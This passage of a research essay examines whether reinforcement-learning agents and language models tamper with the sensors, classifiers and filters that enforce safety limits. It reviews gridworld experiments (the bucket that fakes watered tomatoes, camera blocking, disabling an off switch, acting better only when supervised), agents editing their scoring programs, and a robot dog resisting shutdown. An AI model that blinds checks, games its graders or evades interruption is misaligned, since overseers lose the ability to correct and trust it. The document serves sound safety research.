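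This protection has gaps. An agent can correct for a distortion it knows exactly. A robot whose position always reads 30 metres too low can add the 30 metres back when it navigates, while the boundary check uses the uncorrected number. Tampering hurts the agent's own performance only if it destroys information. The agent may also be able to corrupt just part of the observation. Ring and Orseau's reward-maximising agent uses the box to replace only the reward and still receives everything else. If the world can damage or rewrite the agent's code, the agent can use this information to protect itself while the box keeps supplying full reward. The goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents have to overwrite their observations, which conflicts with their need for accurate information to avoid threats to their code.

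The protection also depends on whether the agent still has work to do. Everitt and colleagues' imaginary car with the GPS bug no longer needs to know its position once it appears to have arrived, so it loses nothing if the reading is wrong. A robot that falsifies its position to get past a boundary still has to deliver a parcel on the other side, and the false position could make that harder.

If the reward program has its own sensors, the agent no longer needs to keep them accurate for its own use, so Everitt and colleagues expect the net incentive to tamper to be stronger. The same should hold for a safety check. For example, a delivery robot might navigate by camera while a separate satellite receiver feeds the boundary check. Engineers often prefer this arrangement because one fault is less likely to disable both systems, but a false signal at the receiver would not affect the robot's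 navigation.

### From rewards to safety limits

No published analysis appears to address an agent's incentive to falsify a GPS position or move a fence to get past a safety limit. The imaginary car is rewarded for arriving, and no boundary is involved. Extending the argument from rewards to limits is therefore an inference, and it works differently for the two main kinds of limit.

In constrained learning, the agent trains on the combined score *r* − *λc*, where *r* is the reward, *c* is the cost and *λ* is the penalty weight. If a program computes the cost from sensor readings, the agent's action can affect the recorded cost *C*₂ through the chain *A*₁ → *Θ*₂ → *O*₂ → *C*₂. When *λ* is above zero, a lower recorded cost raises the score just as a higher reward would, so the reward analysis applies with almost no change.

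A safety filter may have no effect on the score at all. It uses the reading to decide whether a proposed action goes ahead, so the chain is longer:

*A*₁ → *Θ*₂ → *O*₂ → *F*₂ → *S*₃ → *R*₃.

Here *F*₂ is the filter's verdict, *S*₃ is the state that follows, and *R*₃ is the reward for that state. The agent gains from a false verdict only if the filter then passes an action that leads to more reward than the actions it would otherwise have permitted.

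If the tampering affects only the check, the agent can gain at most the difference between its best return without the limit and its best return with it, minus any return it gives up by tampering. A delivery robot has nothing to gain from defeating a boundary around a pond that no route crosses, but it has much to gain if the boundary blocks the fastest route to every customer. By contrast, *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* assumes that the reward-fixing action beats all honest behaviour. The incentive to defeat a safety limit is therefore likely to be weaker than this in many tasks, and strongest where the limit interferes most with the work.

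The closest published statement concerns people who enforce limits. *The Veto Variable* (2026) argues that an agent will treat human enforcement as another part of its environment to shape, and that it has a "formally derived" incentive to modify any enforcement that stands between it and its goal. "Formally derived" is too strong, because the cited analysis by Everitt and colleagues concerns the reward process, and its diagrams can show only that an incentive may exist. Extending the analysis to enforcement is reasonable, but it is an inference.

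*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) treats reward hacking and safety constraints as separate problems, since an agent can satisfy every safety constraint and still exploit a badly specified reward. Its method deals with the reward and assumes that any constraints are well specified. It does not address whether the readings used to check those constraints are accurate.

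*From bits to atoms* (2026), a survey of safety in robots and other physical AI systems, recommends making safety constraints explicit instead of hiding them inside reward functions. This makes the constraints easier to inspect, but it does not stop the agent from influencing the readings they depend on. The survey also lists reward hacking and unsafe exploration among the reasons a planner may choose unsafe actions even when perception is correct. An agent that tampers with its inputs combines a planning failure with a perception failure, because the actions it chooses make its perception incorrect.

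### Does moving a fence change the reading or the danger?

Whether moving the fence counts as input tampering depends on how the designers define danger. *Certifying Safety in Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial Perturbation Attacks* (2022), a study of outside attackers who alter an agent's observations, defines a set *U* of unsafe states in terms of the true state, which it treats as separate from camera images and other observations. If the delivery robot's designers do the same, the road belongs to *U* wherever the fence stands. If the camera measures the robot's distance from the fence, the fence's position plays the role of *Θ*, because it determines how that distance relates to the robot's distance from the road. A robot that moves the fence across the road takes *Θ* outside its intended range, so the move fits the formal definition of input tampering.

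The designers might instead have written the rule as "never go beyond the fence". The fence then defines the danger, so a robot that is on the road but inside the moved fence is obeying the rule, and the camera's reading and the check's verdict are both correct. The robot has changed the rule itself, because the physical fence is part of the rule.

In one version of Everitt and colleagues' grid world, the values of a diamond and a rock depend on two squares, and each value switches between −1 and +1 when the agent stands on its square. A standard agent does best by setting both values to +1 and collecting rocks as well as diamonds. Everitt and colleagues class this as tampering with the reward function, although the agent has only walked across a grid. They note that an ordinary description of the environment isn't enough to determine whether this is tampering, since someone has to specify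 which parts of the world count as the reward function. Whether moving a fence is tampering also depends on what someone specifies. The delivery robot's designers care about the road, so for them the fence is a marker and moving it is input tampering.

Some fences also make a place safe, for example by keeping cars out of a loading yard. If the robot moves such a fence, it changes the true state as well as the reading. Cars may then enter the yard, but a check that compares the robot's position with a stored map will still classify the yard as safe.

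A fence often marks the limits of what Amodei and colleagues call bounded exploration. They suggest letting an agent explore freely within a region where even its worst action would do limited harm or allow recovery. Designers need evidence to conclude that a region meets this condition. Moving the fence enlarges the region that the check permits, but the designers' evidence still covers only the original one.

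### Are constraints part of the objective?

After OpenAI released *Safety Gym*, a set of simulated tasks that keep safety costs separate from reward, AI safety researchers Evan Hubinger and Rohin Shah discussed a closely related question, starting with what safe exploration means. In *Exploring safe exploration* (2020), Hubinger objected to defining it as avoiding accidental mistakes. Hubinger argued that any unintended failure is an accident to an engineer, so the definition covers most of AI safety. To the agent, an accident is a failure to get what it was aiming for, and avoiding those just means making the agent more capable.

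Hubinger proposed a narrower definition based on when exploration is useful. Training is usually divided into separate episodes, and ordinary training encourages exploration that helps the agent get more reward within the current episode. Designers have to deliberately add exploration that gathers information useful only in later episodes, and it can lower the reward in the current one. Hubinger defined safe exploration research as work on making this added exploration less harmful.

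Shah replied that the "accidental mistake" definition described current usage in machine learning. Shah agreed that it made little sense for powerful AI systems but thought it worked well for present ones. Engineers want to train a self-driving car without any collisions, and they can use their own knowledge to guide the training. Shah cited shielding as an example, and argued that none of the existing algorithms under discussion improved exploration from the agent's perspective rather than the engineer's.

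Hubinger and Shah largely agreed on constraints. Hubinger would generally include them in the "base objective", the objective that training optimises, "only specified slightly differently". Constrained learning is then less about safe exploration than about writing an objective that captures what the designers want. Shah also placed the constraints in the base objective, and saw specifying them separately as a practical way to avoid tuning the trade-off between reward and safety by hand.

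If this is right, a recorded cost deserves the same suspicion as a reward. Recording it separately from the reward does not make it harder to falsify, and designers would need an objective under which the agent gains nothing by falsifying readings. Everitt and colleagues propose basing rewards on the agent's whole history or on its beliefs about the world, and the same approach might extend to costs.

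Shah's example of shielding fits the engineer's perspective better. A shield can block actions without adding anything to the objective, so changing the objective's cost term would not remove an incentive to deceive the shield. That incentive comes from the reward the agent could get by going beyond the shield's limits. The engineer would also have to know what the agent can do to the shield's sensors.

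When a robot that has learned to move its fence enters the road, the engineer sees an accident. But by the measure used to train the robot, nothing has gone wrong, because the parcel arrived early and the recorded cost was zero. Under Hubinger's definition, the robot's first chance bump against the fence may count as a failure of safe exploration. Once the robot moves the fence on every trip because this increases its reward within the episode, it is no longer exploring, and the fault lies in the objective.

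## Have agents done this in experiments?

In an early experiment with a learned safety check, an agent got past the check without changing anything the check observed. Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017), in *Trial without Error*, wanted agents to learn Atari video games without a single catastrophe. For about 4.5 hours, a person watched every frame of a slowed-down game. Whenever the agent chose a catastrophic action, the person blocked it, sent a safe action to the game instead, and penalized the agent. A neural network classifier then learned from these decisions to tell catastrophic actions from acceptable ones, and it took over the blocking for another 12 to 24 hours of play at full speed.

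Atari games contain no real danger, so Saunders and colleagues declared certain outcomes catastrophic. In Pong, the agent's paddle must not come close to the bottom of the screen. In Space Invaders, the agent must not shoot its own defensive barriers. In Road Runner, the agent must not lose a life on the first level. Without supervision, agents caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. When the person and then the classifier supervised them, agents learned to play Pong and Space Invaders well and caused no catastrophes.

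### A blind spot in Road Runner

Results were worse in Road Runner, partly because an agent that hasn't mastered the second level can score more points by dying at the right moment and replaying part of the first. This is a form of reward hacking, also known as specification gaming.

An early version of the classifier blocked the usual way of doing this, and deaths were rare at first. After 16 million frames, the agent found another way, which was to run along the very top of the screen to the top right corner and wait there for the coyote. Saunders and colleagues think the classifier misjudged this position because it looks different from other positions in the game. They spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in the classifier's 20,000 labelled training frames, then retrained it.

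| Supervision in Road Runner | Deaths per frame | About one death every |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.005 | 200 frames |
| Early classifier, which failed | 0.002 | 500 frames |
| Classifier retrained on corrected labels | 0.0001 | 10,000 frames |

The figure for the early classifier is an average, and once the agent had found the corner, it died almost as often as an agent with no supervision. The researchers fixed the problem quickly, but only after the deaths, when they had watched videos of the agent to see what was going wrong.

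The screen showed exactly where the bird was and only the classifier's verdict was wrong, so the agent had not tampered with anything. But it reached the classifier's blind spot much as the delivery robot might come to move its fence. Saunders and colleagues describe the agent's exploration as a random search for adversarial examples, which are inputs that a classifier gets wrong. Learning favoured the deaths that the classifier missed, because they led to more points and blocked attempts did not.

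In Pong, the classifier blocked every catastrophe by agents with other network designs and another learning algorithm, and by an agent that the researchers had previously trained to seek out the forbidden zone. The rule in Pong depends only on how low the paddle is, and about 120 labelled catastrophes were enough for the classifier to learn it. This is encouraging for simple checks, but the test was milder than it sounds. The zone-seeking agent was presumably trained without a classifier blocking it, so that training did not select for ways to fool one. Pong also gives the player no way to tamper with the image the classifier sees.

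The classifier also has to stay in place after the agent has learned to behave well. An agent that had mastered Pong still attempted a catastrophic move about once in every hundred episodes. When Saunders and colleagues switched off learning, the rate fell to about a quarter of that, and it fell to zero when they also stopped the agent from choosing actions at random. They attribute the continued attempts to catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses what it learned earlier as it learns new things. If a check can never be removed, a learning agent has unlimited time to come across the check's blind spots.

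More labels would leave fewer blind spots, but they take a great deal of human time. Saunders and colleagues estimate it as

time = seconds per frame × frames per catastrophe × catastrophes needed.

At 0.8 seconds per frame, collecting 120 examples of attempted catastrophes in Pong would take about 4.4 hours with a beginner agent, which attempts one every 166 frames. An agent that has learned to avoid the dangerous zone attempts one about every 100,000 frames, so collecting the same number would take roughly 110 days. For a harder game, in which agents may need 100 million frames to reach all the dangerous places, the estimate is at least a year.

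### Tomatoes and a bucket

The agent could not change the classifier's input in any of these Atari games. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) presents a set of small grid worlds, including one where the agent can change its own observations. Each world records both the reward the agent observes and a performance score hidden from the agent.

In this world, the agent waters tomato plants by walking over them. At every step, each tomato has a 3 per cent chance of drying out, and the agent earns reward for the number of tomatoes that look watered. One square holds a bucket. While the agent stands on that square, every tomato looks watered, as if the agent had put the bucket over its head. The hidden score counts the tomatoes that are actually watered. If the agent stays in the bucket, half of them will be dry after about 23 steps and about 95 per cent by the end of a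 100-step episode, while the observed reward stays at its maximum.

Leike and colleagues trained two standard learning algorithms, A2C and Rainbow, for a million steps each. Both learned to collect a high observed reward by using the bucket to alter their observations instead of watering tomatoes, and did badly on the hidden score. The bucket also prevents the agent from seeing which tomatoes are dry, but this doesn't reduce its observed reward, because it can earn full reward by standing still.

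Leike and colleagues expected this result because neither algorithm has a way to avoid it. They also object to their own test, because the agent has no way to know that the square is not a clever solution, such as a switch for a sprinkler that waters all the tomatoes at once. In both cases the agent steps onto a square, every tomato looks watered, and the reward goes up, so an agent that learns only from observed reward cannot tell the two apart. The experiment therefore demonstrates input tampering, but it is not evidence that the agent was trying to deceive anyone.

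### Blocking a camera that ends the task

The bucket corrupts a reward, whereas the camera in the Camera Dropbox environment comes closer to a safety check because it determines whether the agent may continue. In this environment, from *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), an agent on a small grid with two boxes and a hole is meant to push one box into the hole and stop. The camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in. However, the agent can block the camera's view with a box and then push both boxes into the hole.

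The agent earns 1 point for each box and loses 0.01 for each step, whatever the camera sees. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, gives the limit on an episode as 50 steps, so the step penalty is at most 0.5 points. An episode with two boxes therefore scores at least 1.5 points and an episode with one box scores less than 1, so blocking the camera to get a second box raises the agent's score however long the detour takes.

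In data released by Farquhar and colleagues, a neural-network agent trained with ordinary reinforcement learning blocked the camera and scored twice in 91.5 per cent of cases. It did the task as intended in 7.7 per cent. The experiment tested a remedy that limits how far ahead the agent optimises, and with the remedy the rate of camera-blocking was zero. Heath re-examined the released data but did not repeat the full training.

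As with a safety filter, the agent gains from deceiving the camera only because it can then continue and collect more reward. The researchers designed the environment so that tampering was possible and increased reward, and putting a second box in a hole is harmless. The result is evidence that ordinary training will teach an agent to blind a check when doing so is easy and brings a large reward. It doesn't show how often real tasks offer such an opportunity.

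### Language models among the tomatoes

The agents in these worlds started from nothing and learned from millions of steps. A language model already knows what a tomato and a bucket are, so it might behave differently. Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, turned the 2017 gridworlds into text and gave them to four models, all dating from 2025, without any training on the task. Each model played 100 episodes of up to 50 steps in each world. These were the average scores for watering tomatoes:

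| Model | Observed reward | Hidden performance |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 10.72 | 3.64 |
| GPT-5-mini | 13.26 | 3.41 |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 5.01 | 5.01 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 7.78 | 3.78 |

GPT-5-mini's observed reward was nearly four times its hidden score, which Çağatan and Zhao consider consistent with exploiting the observation channel. Qwen3-235B-Instruct's two scores were equal. Any time spent in the bucket makes dry tomatoes look watered, so Qwen must have rarely or never stood there.

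It is hard to call this exploitation, because the prompts didn't mention a goal or a reward. Each model was given the grid, the agent's symbol, the four possible moves, and its last few observations and actions. Çağatan and Zhao left out the goal and reward on purpose, so that models would not recognise the test and imitate safe behaviour. But a model that doesn't know it earns reward for watered-looking tomatoes can't be choosing the bucket to get that reward. It may have gone to the bucket because an unusual symbol on a grid looks like a destination, and stayed because the tomatoes then seemed fine.

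Good scores can also come from misunderstanding. In the off-switch gridworld, Qwen3-235B-Thinking did well on the hidden score only because it mistook the tile that shuts it down for an item to collect. Qwen3-235B-Instruct may have avoided the bucket for an equally poor reason. Its hidden score was the best of the four, but only about a third of the estimated maximum of 15. That estimate comes from the original study, where episodes could last twice as long.

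Çağatan and Zhao tested whether an unclear task was to blame, using a different environment called Boat Race. The agent should sail laps around a track, but it can also collect reward by moving back and forth over one square. When they told Qwen3-235B-Instruct to complete laps, its hidden score rose from −9.06 to 21.96. Qwen3-235B-Thinking scored 48.42 without that instruction, so they conclude that the prompt was not the main problem. Yet stating the goal closed more than half of the gap between the two models. Without the instruction, Qwen3-235B-Instruct's observed reward was −19.94, even lower than its hidden score, so it was playing badly by both measures rather than gaming the reward. A tomato test with the goal stated would be more informative, but the study doesn't include one.

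An agent can show a gap between its observed reward and its hidden score even if it ignores the check completely. In a world called Absent Supervisor, a shortcut to the goal carries a 30-point penalty. The hidden score always includes the penalty, but the observed reward includes it only when a supervisor is present, in half of the episodes. An agent that always takes the shortcut therefore averages a gap of 15 points. GPT-5-mini's gap was 14.70, and all four models preferred the shortcut whether or not the supervisor was there.

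Çağatan and Zhao also used reinforcement learning to train smaller models, with up to 14 billion parameters, on this world, and the result was more worrying. The largest model reached an observed reward of roughly 40 and a hidden score of roughly 25. The goal is worth 50 points, minus one for each step, so an agent that always took the shortcut would average an observed reward of less than 35. The model's higher reward suggests that it had learned to take the long way round when the supervisor was present and the shortcut when it was absent, so its good behaviour depended on the check even though no observation was false. The training did not include the tomato world, so it is unknown whether reward would teach a language model to use the bucket.

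### A safe-exploration test with honest readings

The language models did far better on Island Navigation, the gridworld that Leike and colleagues designed to test safe exploration. A robot that isn't waterproof has to reach a goal on an island without touching the water. In the original version, the agent also receives a safety signal at every step that gives its exact distance in squares from the nearest water. The two 2017 algorithms learned the route, but each stepped into the water more than 100 times while learning it, because neither was built to use the signal.

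In the 2026 study, the four language models nearly solved the task without training. They scored between 43.70 and 45.98, and Çağatan and Zhao put the maximum at about 45. The models could evidently recognise water on a map and walk around it. That ability is useful, but it differs from learning by trial and error without accidents, because these models weren't learning.

When Çağatan and Zhao trained smaller models on the same island, most learned to walk into the water. They treated water as the goal, probably because reaching either one ends the episode. The agent loses a point for each step, so an episode that ended in the water after five steps lost far fewer points than one spent wandering for 50. The training algorithm compares attempts, so it reinforced the short episodes that ended in the water. One training run of the largest model got past this problem and came close to the maximum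 score, but other runs of the same model did not.

In Island Navigation, the agent cannot make the water look further away than it is, so a high score is no evidence about an agent that can alter what its safety checks observe. In the tomato world, observations can be false, but no square is dangerous. An experiment on tampering with a safety check during exploration would need both real danger and observations the agent can falsify, for example an island where the agent could alter its own distance reading.

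### Dirt under a rug

In 2016, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* described a hypothetical cleaning robot that covers up messes. Osei (2026) simulated such a robot in *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* and tested a cost signal as a remedy. The robot moves around a grid of 25 squares with four patches of dirt and a bin. It can vacuum up one patch at a time and carry it to the bin, or put a rug over the dirt. A sensor counts the squares that do not look dirty, and the robot's reward depends on this count. The true score counts only the dirt that reaches the bin.

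The robot can raise the sensor's count in two ways without doing the intended task. Covering dirt is input tampering as Everitt and colleagues define it, because it changes the relationship between how a square looks and whether it is dirty. Picking up dirt and never delivering it is only gaming, because the square is clean and the sensor reports that correctly.

After 500 episodes of training on the sensor's reward, the robot's final policy covered two patches and delivered none. The sensor's count was 23 out of a possible 24. The count starts at 20, so three patches must have disappeared from view, but Osei accounts for only the two under rugs. The third may have been one that the robot picked up and kept.

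The remedy adds a cost of 1 each time the robot covers dirt, and another 1 if it is still carrying dirt when the episode ends. Training subtracts twice this cost from the reward. Leaving aside some extra guidance towards dirt and the bin, covering a patch now earns 1 − 2 = −1 points and delivering one still earns 1. Osei proves that in this world

rise in the sensor's count = patches delivered + total cost.

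The cost therefore equals the amount by which the sensor overcounts the robot's deliveries. If designers could keep the robot's total cost from exceeding *K*, the rise in the count could never exceed the number of deliveries by more than *K*. Osei did not test such a hard limit.

With the penalty, the final policy covered nothing and delivered two of the four patches. Osei says this policy avoids both kinds of cheating, but in the reported figures the count rises by 3, with two deliveries and a cost of 1. Since the robot used no rugs, that cost must come from a patch it picked up and never delivered.

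It is also unclear how much of the improvement came from the cost signal. The second robot trained for 800 episodes instead of 500, and half of each batch of its training data came from demonstrations of honest cleaning. In an earlier version, the program accidentally overwrote these demonstrations, and the robot's true score fell back towards the first robot's. Osei doesn't report results for a robot trained with the demonstrations but without the cost signal. All the training and testing used one fixed layout, so the remedy might not work in another room.

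A bigger obstacle to using this remedy on a real robot is that the program has to detect when the robot covers dirt. The simulator can do this because it carries out the action. In a real building, designers would need a second sensor to detect the rug, and the robot might be able to fool that one too. They would also have to think of rugs beforehand, since the penalty applies only to the tricks they have listed.

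### Software agents and physical robots

Software agents have altered the programs or tests that judge their work. Atinafu and Cohen (2026), in *RewardHackingAgents*, asked agents built on two small open language models to improve machine-learning programs, and left the scoring program where the agents could edit it. Nothing in the instructions suggested tampering, but the agents tried to change the scoring in half of the episodes. None succeeded when the researchers computed the score with a clean copy that the agents couldn't reach. The rate was the same for both models, and two agent designs ran equally often, so one design may have always edited the scoring program and the other never. Farquhar and colleagues found a subtler case with a language model that wrote both a program and some of its tests. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write tests that were correct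 but very easy to pass. Its reward rose while its programs did badly on separate, more thorough tests.

There appears to be no documented case of a physical robot corrupting its own safety sensor. The 2017 gripper blocked a camera's view of its task, but the camera was not a safety sensor. The nearest case on real hardware is probably in Palisade Research's *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models, on robots!*, where a language model controlling a robot dog sometimes acted to prevent its shutdown after seeing a person press the shutdown button. The lack of cases is only weak evidence that robots would not corrupt their sensors, because most safe-exploration experiments run in simulators, where an agent usually has no sensor to corrupt.

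## Does a safety filter teach an agent to work around it?

When a safety filter replaces an action, the agent receives a reward for an action it did not choose. Depending on the learning algorithm, the agent may learn to avoid the filter, as the Road Runner agent did when it found a corner where the classifier failed, or it may learn as if the filter did not exist.

*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) gives the example of a warehouse robot that can sort boxes indoors or carry boxes in from outside. Sorting earns 0.6 points and carrying earns 1, because carrying matters more. But it rains half the time, and then a person has to shut the robot down and bring it in, so it earns nothing. The person only wants to keep the robot dry, but the shutdowns lower the average reward for carrying to 0.5, which gives the robot a reason to stay indoors and sort.

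Orseau and Armstrong call an agent safely interruptible if interruptions leave no lasting bias of this kind. In the long run, it should behave as though nobody will interrupt it again, so it neither avoids interruptions nor seeks them. To achieve this, they treat an interruption as a temporary change to the agent's policy instead of an event in its environment.

### Chosen and executed actions

Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, generalised this idea. An ordinary Markov decision process assumes that the environment receives whatever action the policy picks. Their modified-action Markov decision process adds an action-selection function,

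*P*ₐ(*a* | *π*, *s*),

which gives the probability that the agent actually carries out action *a* in state *s* when its policy is *π*. Without a filter, this is just *π*(*a* | *s*). A simple filter sets the probability of every forbidden action to zero and scales up the rest until they add to 1. Suppose the delivery robot's policy picks a shortcut along the road 80 per cent of the time, a detour 15 per cent and waiting 5 per cent. If the filter forbids the shortcut, the robot takes the detour 75 per cent of the time and waits 25 per cent.

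The function can depend on the whole policy as well as the action it picks, so the model also covers a supervisor who inspects a neural network's inner workings before letting the agent proceed. It covers unwanted changes too, such as damage to a robot's motors.

Langlois and Everitt identify two incentives that a learning algorithm may have. With an *adversarial state incentive*, the algorithm prefers policies that steer towards states where the filter constrains the agent less, for example by hiding from a supervisor or disabling an off switch. With an *adversarial policy incentive*, it prefers policies that avoid triggering the filter at the current step, for example by making the policy look acceptable to an inspector. "Adversarial" is a strong word for some of this behaviour, because designers want a robot to take a detour when the filter would block the shortcut.

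The paper's model can represent false sensor readings, although the paper does not discuss them. The state includes the fence's location and the error in the position signal. A robot that moves the fence reaches a state where the filter blocks less, so input tampering falls under the state incentive.

### What the update rules leave out

Q-learning and Sarsa are two standard learning algorithms. Each keeps a table of values *Q*(*s*, *a*), which estimate the return from taking action *a* in state *s*. After every step, the algorithm moves the entry for the executed action a little towards a target. The target is the reward *R* plus the discounted value of the next state *s*′, and the algorithms differ in how they work out that value. There are two ways to adapt Sarsa to modified actions, which Langlois and Everitt call virtual and empirical:

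| Algorithm | Target | Next action *a*′ |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | *R* + *γ* max *Q*(*s*′, *a*′) | The action with the highest value |
| Virtual Sarsa | *R* + *γQ*(*s*′, *a*′) | A fresh draw from the agent's own policy |
| Empirical Sarsa | *R* + *γQ*(*s*′, *a*′) | The action the agent actually carries out next |

The Q-learning target does not include the action-selection function, so a filter affects how often the algorithm updates each table entry but not the value the entry approaches. In the long run, the table holds the correct values for a world without the filter, and the policy acts on them. Virtual Sarsa ends up with the same table because its policy gradually shifts to picking the highest-valued action. Orseau and Armstrong had proposed the same change to Sarsa for interruptions, under the name Safe Sarsa.

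In empirical Sarsa, the filter's replacements enter the target through *a*′. States where the filter's interventions often reduce the agent's return get lower values, so the algorithm learns to avoid them. But it chooses the current action by taking the highest entry in the table, and each entry estimates the value of an action if the agent carries it out. Empirical Sarsa therefore has the state incentive but not the policy incentive.

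Orseau and Armstrong use a two-state example to prove that ordinary Sarsa is not safely interruptible. Without interruptions, the best plan passes through both states and is worth 2. If the agent is interrupted at least half the time in the second state, the same plan is worth at most 1.75. Staying in the first state is worth 1.8, so Sarsa learns never to enter the second.

Other methods maximise reward directly. An evolution strategy, for instance, tries many variations of a policy and favours those with the highest total reward while the filter is in place. Direct maximisation therefore creates both incentives, since a policy can raise its total by changing the state or by changing how it looks to the filter.

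Suppose the delivery robot earns 10 points by the road shortcut and 4 by the detour. At the fence, the filter blocks the shortcut and sends the robot round the detour. The robot can also shift the fence, which takes time and loses it 2 points, and the filter then lets it take the shortcut. If we ignore discounting, driving up to the unshifted fence is actually worth 4, and shifting it first is worth 8. Empirical Sarsa and direct maximisation use these values, so they favour shifting the fence. Q-learning and virtual Sarsa value driving up to the unshifted fence at 10, as though the shortcut were open, so the robot leaves the fence alone. It then tries the shortcut on every trip and ends up on the detour every time.

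### A filter that always blocks

The proofs for Q-learning and both versions of Sarsa assume that the agent carries out every action in every state infinitely often. Empirical Sarsa also needs a stable solution, and Langlois and Everitt construct a small case where none exists.

A strict safety filter violates the first assumption. If it always blocks the shortcut at the unshifted fence, Q-learning never learns that the shortcut is worth 10 there. If its estimate for the shortcut there starts at zero, the best known option is the detour, worth 4. If the robot ever shifts the fence by chance and gets through, Q-learning will learn that the shortcut is worth 10 from the new position. Shifting the fence then has an estimated value of 8, compared with 4 for the detour, so Q-learning favours shifting it too.

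Orseau and Armstrong recognised that always interrupting an agent in some situations can prevent it from learning the best policy. They propose interrupting with a probability that starts below 1 and approaches it over time, so that the agent sometimes carries on. This may be acceptable for a robot that only risks getting wet, but safe exploration requires the filter to block dangerous actions from the start. The proof that Q-learning ignores a filter is therefore least useful for filters that block dangerous actions.

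### An off switch and a bottle of whisky

In two of the gridworlds that Leike and colleagues published in 2017, something overrides the agent's actions. In the off-switch world, the agent walks down a corridor to a goal. On one square, an interruption has a 50 per cent chance of holding the agent there until the episode ends. A button off the direct route disables the interruption. In the whisky world, a bottle stands on the way to gold worth 50 points. Drinking from it earns 5 points but makes 90 per cent of the agent's later actions random. The designers wanted the agent to leave both the button and the bottle alone.

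Langlois and Everitt tested four algorithms on slightly modified versions. They shrank the whisky world to four squares by two and biased the random actions away from the gold, since stumbling about costs less on a small grid. In the off-switch world, they added a square to hold interrupted agents, so that an interruption depended only on the current state. The trained policies behaved as follows:

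| Algorithm | Disables the off switch? | Drinks the whisky? |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | No | Yes |
| Virtual Sarsa | No | Yes |
| Empirical Sarsa | Yes | No |
| Evolution strategy | Yes | No |

The paper is inconsistent about the size of the experiment. Its main text gives 100 million training steps and plots 15 runs per algorithm, while its appendix describes 10 runs of 10 million steps. According to the appendix, all runs of each algorithm ended with the same behaviour. However, some virtual Sarsa runs switched between strategies in the off-switch world during training. Langlois and Everitt think the cause was probably the fixed learning rate, which they used because the rate their theory calls for was extremely slow there.

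No algorithm behaved as intended in both worlds, because in both of them the executed action can differ from the chosen one. An algorithm that ignores this difference gains nothing by pressing the button that disables the switch, but it takes the whisky for the 5 points because it also ignores the stumbling that follows. An algorithm that accounts for the difference avoids the whisky and disables the switch. The designers want the agent to accept a supervisor's interruption and to avoid harming itself, but the action-selection function does not distinguish interruption from self-harm.

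Designers can make the distinction themselves by choosing which action to record. Q-learning ignores the override if the learning data contain the executed action, but accounts for it as part of how the world responds if they contain the chosen action. Recording the executed action in the off-switch world and the chosen action in the whisky world would give the right behaviour in both. This works only if the override depends on what the policy picks in the current state, so it cannot handle a supervisor who inspects the whole policy.

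Leike and colleagues had already found that this detail matters for neural networks. Rainbow, a deep-learning relative of Q-learning, ignored the interruptions only after a small code change made it learn from the executed action. A2C learned to press the button. Rainbow drank the whisky, but a version with a Sarsa update avoided it. Leike and colleagues attributed the difference to whether an algorithm learns about the policy it is following (on-policy) or about the best one (off-policy). Virtual Sarsa is a counterexample because it learns on-policy but still ignores overrides.

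Langlois and Everitt also tried overseeing agents with an imperfect simulation. In that setup, only the evolution strategy learned to behave well in the simulated test and badly outside it.

### Putting the filter in the environment or the policy

Much recent work on safety filters deliberately makes the agent account for them. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) treats the filter as part of the environment. The agent records the action it proposed, and the next state depends on what the filter let through. The main theorem assumes a "perfect" filter, which blocks an action only if it could take the agent out of the largest region where it can stay safe forever. With such a filter, the agent is safe throughout training, and the best policy it can learn earns as much reward as the best safe policy. In simulations, the agents broke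 no constraints and ended up performing at least as well as agents without a filter.

This answers a common worry that filters hold agents back. It also gives even Q-learning an incentive to seek states where the filter constrains it less. That is harmless with a perfect filter, because those states do offer more safe actions. But the definition requires the filter's output to depend only on the true state and the proposed action, which excludes a filter that uses a corruptible position signal. In the fence example, a learner that records its proposals would assign a value of 4 to the unshifted fence and 8 to shifting it, so it would have the incentive that recording executed actions was meant to remove.

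Engineers have good reasons to accept this. Oh and colleagues cite earlier reports that a policy unaware of its filter can keep proposing unsafe actions, which makes the robot's movements jerky and inefficient. In *FAITH* (2026), removing the filter from the training environment lowered the return, because the policy no longer adapted to it, and slightly reduced safety. In *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026), Wu, Yang and colleagues trained four-legged robots to play a game in which each tries to reach the other's touchdown line. A robot loses immediately if it falls, leaves the field or causes a collision. With the same filter in training and in play, their simulated robots won more often than robots trained by eight other safe-learning methods.

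A policy that adapts to a filter may come to rely on it. In *CBF-RL* (2025), a policy trained with only a filter did well while the filter was active and much worse without it. A policy trained with both a filter and a safety term in its reward still reached its goal without the filter.

The filter can also be the policy's final layer, so that learning accounts for how the filter changes each proposed action. Markgraf and colleagues compared this placement with putting the filter in the environment, for filters that project an unsafe action onto the nearest safe one. They prove that the best achievable return is the same in both cases. Moving the filter into the policy should therefore not remove any gain an agent can get by corrupting the filter's readings.

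How easily an agent learns does depend on whether the filter is in the environment or inside the policy. Many unsafe proposals lead to the same safe action, which Markgraf and colleagues call action aliasing. If a robot is 1 metre from its limit, proposals to move 3 metres and 30 metres both become a move of 1 metre and earn the same reward, so the reward gives the agent no sign that 3 metres was closer. For one class of algorithms with random policies, the two placements produce identical updates. For an algorithm with a deterministic policy, a filter inside the policy often did worse in simulation, and some training runs failed. Extra training terms fixed this, and the modified versions matched or beat a filter in the environment, but they needed 2 to 10 times as much computation.

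### Penalties for blocked actions

The usual remedy for action aliasing, when the filter is in the environment, is to penalise the agent whenever the filter intervenes. If the policy proposes *a*₀ and the filter substitutes *a*, the reward becomes

*r* − *w*‖*a*₀ − *a*‖²,

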